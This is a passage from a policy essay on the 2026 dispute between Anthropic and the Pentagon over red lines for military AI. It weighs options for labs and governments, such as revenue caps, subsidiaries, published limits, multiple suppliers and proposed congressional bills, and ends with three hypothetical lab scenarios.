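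Wiblin replies that Thompson moves from predicting what a powerful government will do to accepting it, and that the prediction doesn't fit this dispute. Officials who feared a private company with power comparable to nuclear weapons would have worried about the whole industry. They would have tried to stop designs from leaking to China and asked Congress for new laws. Instead, the government punished one company and signed contracts with its rivals. Wiblin's argument is a better response to the charge that Anthropic's resistance was naive than to Thompson's long-term worry. If one lab ever had a model that no competitor could match, the lab's limits on its use would amount to national policy, and the government's freedom to buy elsewhere would be a poor defence.

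### Whether private limits delay public ones

In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026), a Harvard law student, agrees with the red lines and thinks the designation was an abuse of power, but says it wasn't Anthropic's role to draw the lines. He calls the practice "reverse regulation" because a private firm dictates terms to a public institution. He also argues that the limits are fragile, since a new chief executive or board could quietly drop them.

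Gantt's most original argument is that if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, the public wouldn't have learned how the administration wanted to use AI, and Congress would have faced less pressure to act. This is a stronger objection to limits that a company negotiates quietly than to a public refusal, since, as Gantt admits, the standoff became a spectacle. A lab that cares about democratic control therefore has a reason to publish its terms and to say openly when a government rejects them.

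Gantt supports his argument with the history of surveillance law. A Senate committee exposed domestic spying in the 1970s, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. He also cites the 2008 amendments, but these expanded the government's power to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants and protected phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier cooperation. The 2015 law that ended bulk collection of phone records is a better example. Exposure can lead to good law, but it took two years in that case and doesn't always do so. A supplier's limit might do some good in the meantime.

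In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) call Amodei's stance admirable but mostly posturing, since Anthropic is selling itself as the moral brand and knew what to expect when it signed with the Pentagon and Palantir. They also think the Pentagon may reasonably insist on products that meet its needs, because tanks and hand grenades don't come with ethical guardrails. In their view, both sides should be free to walk away, and only the government's threats were inappropriate. If the public finds these military uses unacceptable, they say, it should pass laws against them and strengthen the legal protections around government purchasing.

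An advantage of this view is that people can accept it without believing in Anthropic's good character. A company can turn down a sale without representing the public. But the view gives a lab no guidance on what to agree to before Congress acts.

The investor Marc Andreessen accused people who want Congress to regulate AI of hypocrisy, writing that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who has called for more oversight for years, answers that it matters what the government does with its control. Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for safety and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. That answers Andreessen's charge, but the government that would enforce AI safety rules also tried to punish Anthropic. People who want strong regulators still need to say how they would stop officials from using those powers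 against companies those officials dislike.

### Unelected investors and founders

A lab that gave up government contracts for private money wouldn't become more democratic, because nobody elected its investors either. At Anthropic, a majority of the seven founders controls half the votes, and the shareholders include funds that belong to foreign states. The founders and investors would still decide which companies can use the model and what it refuses to do for millions of private users. The subtitle of The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* says Amodei, like all chief executives, wants "to write his own rules", a criticism that would apply whether or not Anthropic sold anything to the Pentagon.

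Even when a company accepts the government's terms, unelected people still set some of the limits. OpenAI agreed to all lawful uses, but its head of national security partnerships said the company still controls how it trains its models and "what types of requests the models refuse". Its engineers and managers make those decisions, which affect private users as well as soldiers.

Private money can also affect government more directly than a contract term does. Fortune reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safety and regulation. The group opposes others backed by OpenAI investors. Gantt thinks a company claiming to act for everyone displaces democracy more completely than a lobbyist who pursues a narrow interest. But the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's contract terms and hire a competitor within hours. If campaign money helps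 elect the people who write AI law, that law binds every agency and supplier until Congress changes it.

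## Arrangements between refusal and full acceptance

A company can sell to the government without permitting every lawful use. It can limit how much it sells, what it sells and on what terms. Governments can also change how they buy AI, and legislators can decide which uses to allow, so that less depends on what one supplier will accept.

### Capping the government's share of revenue

A board can cap the government's share of revenue at, say, 10% and turn down public work that would exceed it. Sales through resellers have to count toward the cap, or the company could stay under it while a defence contractor sold its model to the army.

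A cap can also force a company to give up government work at a bad time, because the government's share of revenue rises when private sales fall. Suppose a company earns $90 million from private customers and $10 million from public ones, exactly at its 10% cap. If private sales drop by a third, the public share rises to 14%, and the company has to give up a third of its public work when its revenue has already fallen. It could avoid this by promising instead to hold enough cash to run for 18 months without its largest customer, which would also protect it from a private customer's demands.

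Neither rule would have prevented the government's measures against Anthropic in 2026.

### Limiting the kind of work

A company can sell agencies its finished product and take no government research money, roughly as Fairchild did with its chips. This keeps an agency from steering the company's research. This arrangement is harder with AI because agencies often want changes, such as a model that refuses less often over classified documents. If the agency pays for the changes, it gets a say in what the engineers do. If the company pays, it can recover the money only from that agency. The company would do best to pay only for changes that other customers also want.

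Other companies have limited themselves to civilian or defensive work, as Google largely did on weapons after 2018. That avoids most arguments about killing, but defensive weapons can still operate without human control. Sanders and Schneier point to the Phalanx, a ship's gun from the 1980s that finds and shoots down incoming missiles by itself. Emil Michael told a Senate hearing in May that the planned Golden Dome missile shield needs an autonomous element because an interceptor might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. A lab that helped build it would be breaking a ban on fully autonomous weapons, even though the work is defensive.

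Civilian agencies can profile people too, including those that handle tax and immigration. The president's order of 27 February applied to every agency, so a lab with only civilian agencies as customers could lose them all in a day, though it would be less likely to provoke such an order.

A separate subsidiary can hold the security clearances and submit to government audits while the rest of the company operates normally. Google sells to American public bodies through a subsidiary called Google Public Sector. BAE Systems, a British arms maker, runs its American business under an agreement that restricts the parent's access to classified work. These arrangements protect secrets and limit legal liability. They would not have protected Anthropic from exclusion, because the Pentagon excluded its products regardless of which company supplied them. A separately trained government model might avoid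 such an exclusion, but at enormous cost, and people would still hold the parent responsible for what the model did.

A lab that sells to several allied governments is hurt less if it loses any one of them. If Britain and Japan have accepted its limits on use, it can also show that a democracy can work with them. But the US government can still cut an American lab off from its allied customers. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the export restrictions of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A lab supplying those models to allied ministries would have lost all of those customers at once.

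### Publishing limits, alone or together

A lab can publish its red lines before it signs anything, so that no customer can claim to be surprised by them. Anthropic found that a customer can still change its mind, but publishing the red lines makes it harder to accuse the lab of hiding something.

Published limits would be more useful if the lab stated who interprets them and how it can change them. It could agree definitions with the customer before signing, send disputes to a court while the work continues, and give staff and customers 90 days to object before any change to its limits takes effect. A determined board could still drop a limit, but it would have to do so in public.

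If competing companies all agreed to refuse the same uses, an agency couldn't simply hire another company when one refused. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) mentions a precedent, an open letter in which robot makers promised not to weaponise general-purpose robots. Boston Dynamics and five other firms signed it in 2022. They exempted technologies that governments already used for defence, so they gave up little by signing. A seller's promise also does little if the customer can buy through someone else. In 2024 Chinese state media showed soldiers with a rifle-carrying robot dog that observers identified as made by Unitree, one of the signatories, which said it didn't sell to the military.

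Each AI company also gains by signing a contract when the others refuse, and antitrust law discourages them from agreeing to refuse together. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for legislation, even if the law they want would hurt other firms, so the labs could campaign together for a ban on a use that they couldn't safely agree to boycott. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement under government supervision. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. But the government wants to use military AI, and it would have to approve any agreement to limit it.

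On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord doesn't limit what a public body may do with a model or protect a supplier that refuses a contract term. Anthropic signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld its exclusion, which the accord left in place.

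### Several suppliers, or a model the government holds

Governments can reduce their dependence on any one company by keeping several suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it signed with eight companies in the spring of 2026. Officials who can switch to another model should have less reason to punish a refusal, but the Pentagon already had willing alternatives in February and punished Anthropic anyway.

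Eight contracts also don't guarantee eight working replacements. If staff have built their work around one model, the others help only after someone has tested them on the same tasks. Moving two-thirds of the department's workflows off Claude took more than three months. Several suppliers may also run on the same few clouds, so one cloud company could interrupt them all.

A government that buys from many companies can set the same conditions for all of them. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September. It would cover companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have to report acute security risks within 72 hours and recertify their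 security measures at least every 90 days. The bill deals with spying and model theft, not military use, but a later bill could limit how the military uses the same companies' models.

Open-weight models go further, because once a government has downloaded one, the developer can neither withdraw it nor enforce safeguards. In the Senate hearing, Michael complained that Chinese developers copy American models and take off "the guard rails", which he called very dangerous. Anyone can remove the guard rails from an open model without copying it first. Licences offer weak protection. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama, whose licence then forbade military use.

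Open models are also probably not good enough to replace the best closed ones. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that they have caught up, and cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that it says matched an OpenAI model for under $6 million. That sum covers a training run but not the research behind it, and the strongest closed models were still ahead in the autumn of 2026. A government also needs somewhere to run an open model. The administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The request is part of a $350 billion package that would pass by a special budget procedure, but the House's budget resolution allows the defence committee only $60 billion that way.

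### What Congress has proposed

A law banning a particular use of AI would bind every agency it covers and every supplier, including the owner of an open model. Several senators proposed such laws in 2026. The table draws on Just Security's comparison and MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*.

| Proposal | What it would do | Exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
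| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, from monitoring people in the United States and from killing without human judgement | The secretary can waive the ban on autonomous killing in extraordinary circumstances if the system errs no more often than people do |
| RAIDA Act (Coons and Reed) | Require testing and review of autonomous weapons | Exempts some systems that the secretary finds safer than the alternatives, if people supervise them continuously and Congress doesn't object |
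| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Ban most fully autonomous weapons and require senior approval for high-consequence uses | The Pentagon can delay telling Congress for security reasons |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | Make a named commander answerable for each engagement or class of engagements, and limit the use of personal data, even in support of other agencies | Bars acquiring data only where that violates federal privacy protections |
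| Senate defence authorisation bill | Adopt Slotkin's three bans without the waiver, and require systems that people can supervise and stop | Vaguer on domestic surveillance than rival bills |
| House defence authorisation bill | Make the Pentagon update its directive on autonomous weapons and track AI failures | Leaves the detailed rules to the Pentagon |

The last two are versions of the National Defense Authorization Act, the policy bill that Congress passes every year. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed 50–46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats blocked the debate in protest over the war with Iran, not over AI. Staff from the two armed services committees then began negotiating a compromise. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push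 to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that by early December the negotiations were in their final stage, and party leaders were considering merging the bill with one to fund the government.

If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills lapse. The limits might still survive, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the committee that writes the next bill. His bill with Chris Coons supplied much of the current Senate text.

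The main benefit of a statute is that the Pentagon couldn't rewrite it the way it can rewrite Directive 3000.09. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) criticizes the directive for not defining its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Michael told the Senate hearing that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that he expects it to change more often. If the Senate text became law, the conditional limit on weapons in OpenAI's contract would no longer depend on the directive.

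The Senate text still wouldn't make every vendor limit unnecessary. It keeps the word "appropriate", though Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that it adds some substance, such as manual control if a system fails and records of how the system selected targets. The text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it would have these systems checked by a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two-thirds.

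The bans would not cover most military AI, including systems that suggest targets faster than an officer can check them. According to Just Security, none of the bills specifies how much time or information the officer needs.

A government can also ignore the law. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has refused to follow parts of last year's defence act and has denied that Congress can limit its power. Congress would have to respond by cutting funds, holding hearings or impeaching officials. A supplier with a limit in its contract could at least stop supplying if the contract allowed it. Legal and contractual limits therefore work better together than either does alone.

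European rules leave a similar gap. The European Union's AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places and bans databases of faces scraped indiscriminately from the internet, but it exempts systems that states use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Britain says it opposes weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement, but ministers can change that policy. A European lab selling to an army would need its own red lines about as much as an American one does.

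### When a restriction counts as a security risk

Congress could also protect suppliers that refuse. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, section 4713 treats a supplier's openly declared limit much like a hidden switch. Legislators could require evidence of an adversary, as section 3252 does. More narrowly, they could specify that a restriction isn't "manipulation" if the supplier disclosed it before signing and can't alter it without notice. That test would protect Anthropic's red lines but not a secret update that made a model fail in wartime. The agency could still refuse to buy.

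The law already requires an agency to find that no less intrusive measure would work, but the court's reading greatly weakens that requirement. According to National Law Review, the judges thought that ending Anthropic's contract while voicing the same security concerns would have stigmatised the company just as much. Congress could require agencies to try an ordinary termination first unless they have evidence of deception.

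It might also help to have several agencies decide together whether a company is a supply chain risk. The 2018 act that contains section 4713 also created a council of agencies to judge such risks. According to Mondaq, a designation by that route needs the council's approval, and the company gets 30 days to respond. The Pentagon used the route that lets one agency head act alone. The council would restrain an angry secretary more effectively than an angry president, because the president's appointees sit on it.

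The technology industry would probably support a change. In March the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Meta and Uber, asked the Pentagon to "refine" its approach, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry*. Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that both defence bills contain provisions on supply chain risk, so a clearer definition would fit there.

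### Three invented companies

Suppose a small lab has $20 million in annual revenue, $8 million of it from one ministry. It spends $24 million a year and has $12 million in the bank, so it can last three years, or one if the ministry leaves. Capping government contracts at 10% of revenue wouldn't help, because the lab would need $72 million in private sales to keep the contract. It should ask for six months' paid notice, which would extend the one year to 16 months, and avoid building anything that only the ministry wants. The first salesperson it can spare should look for a second customer abroad. The lab can publish red lines, but it shouldn't promise to hold any that the ministry is likely to test this year.

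A cap would change nothing for a large lab with $60 billion in revenue, 1% of it from government, just above Anthropic's share. On the earlier assumption of a 50% chance of retaliation, refusing would cost this lab an expected $2.1 billion. If a clearer procurement law cut that chance to 10%, the expected cost would fall to about $0.9 billion. The law would be worth more to the lab than any policy it could adopt alone, and the lab can lobby for it alongside its competitors. The lab should also keep selling to civilian agencies and allies under the same published limits. That won't help against export controls, for which it needs cash and a plan for running without foreign users.

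A contractor with $2 billion in revenue, 55% of it from one government, would have to raise private sales from $0.9 billion to $3.3 billion to cut that share to 25% without giving up any public work. That would take about five years at 30% growth a year. Moving some sales from the army to the health department wouldn't help, because one president can order both to stop. Until the contractor has other customers, it can keep only the limits on use that its main customer already accepts. A subsidiary would make its accounts clearer without changing that, and a government policy of using many suppliers would weaken its position further. A statute forbidding certain uses would help it most, because it could then refuse them without losing the work to a rival.
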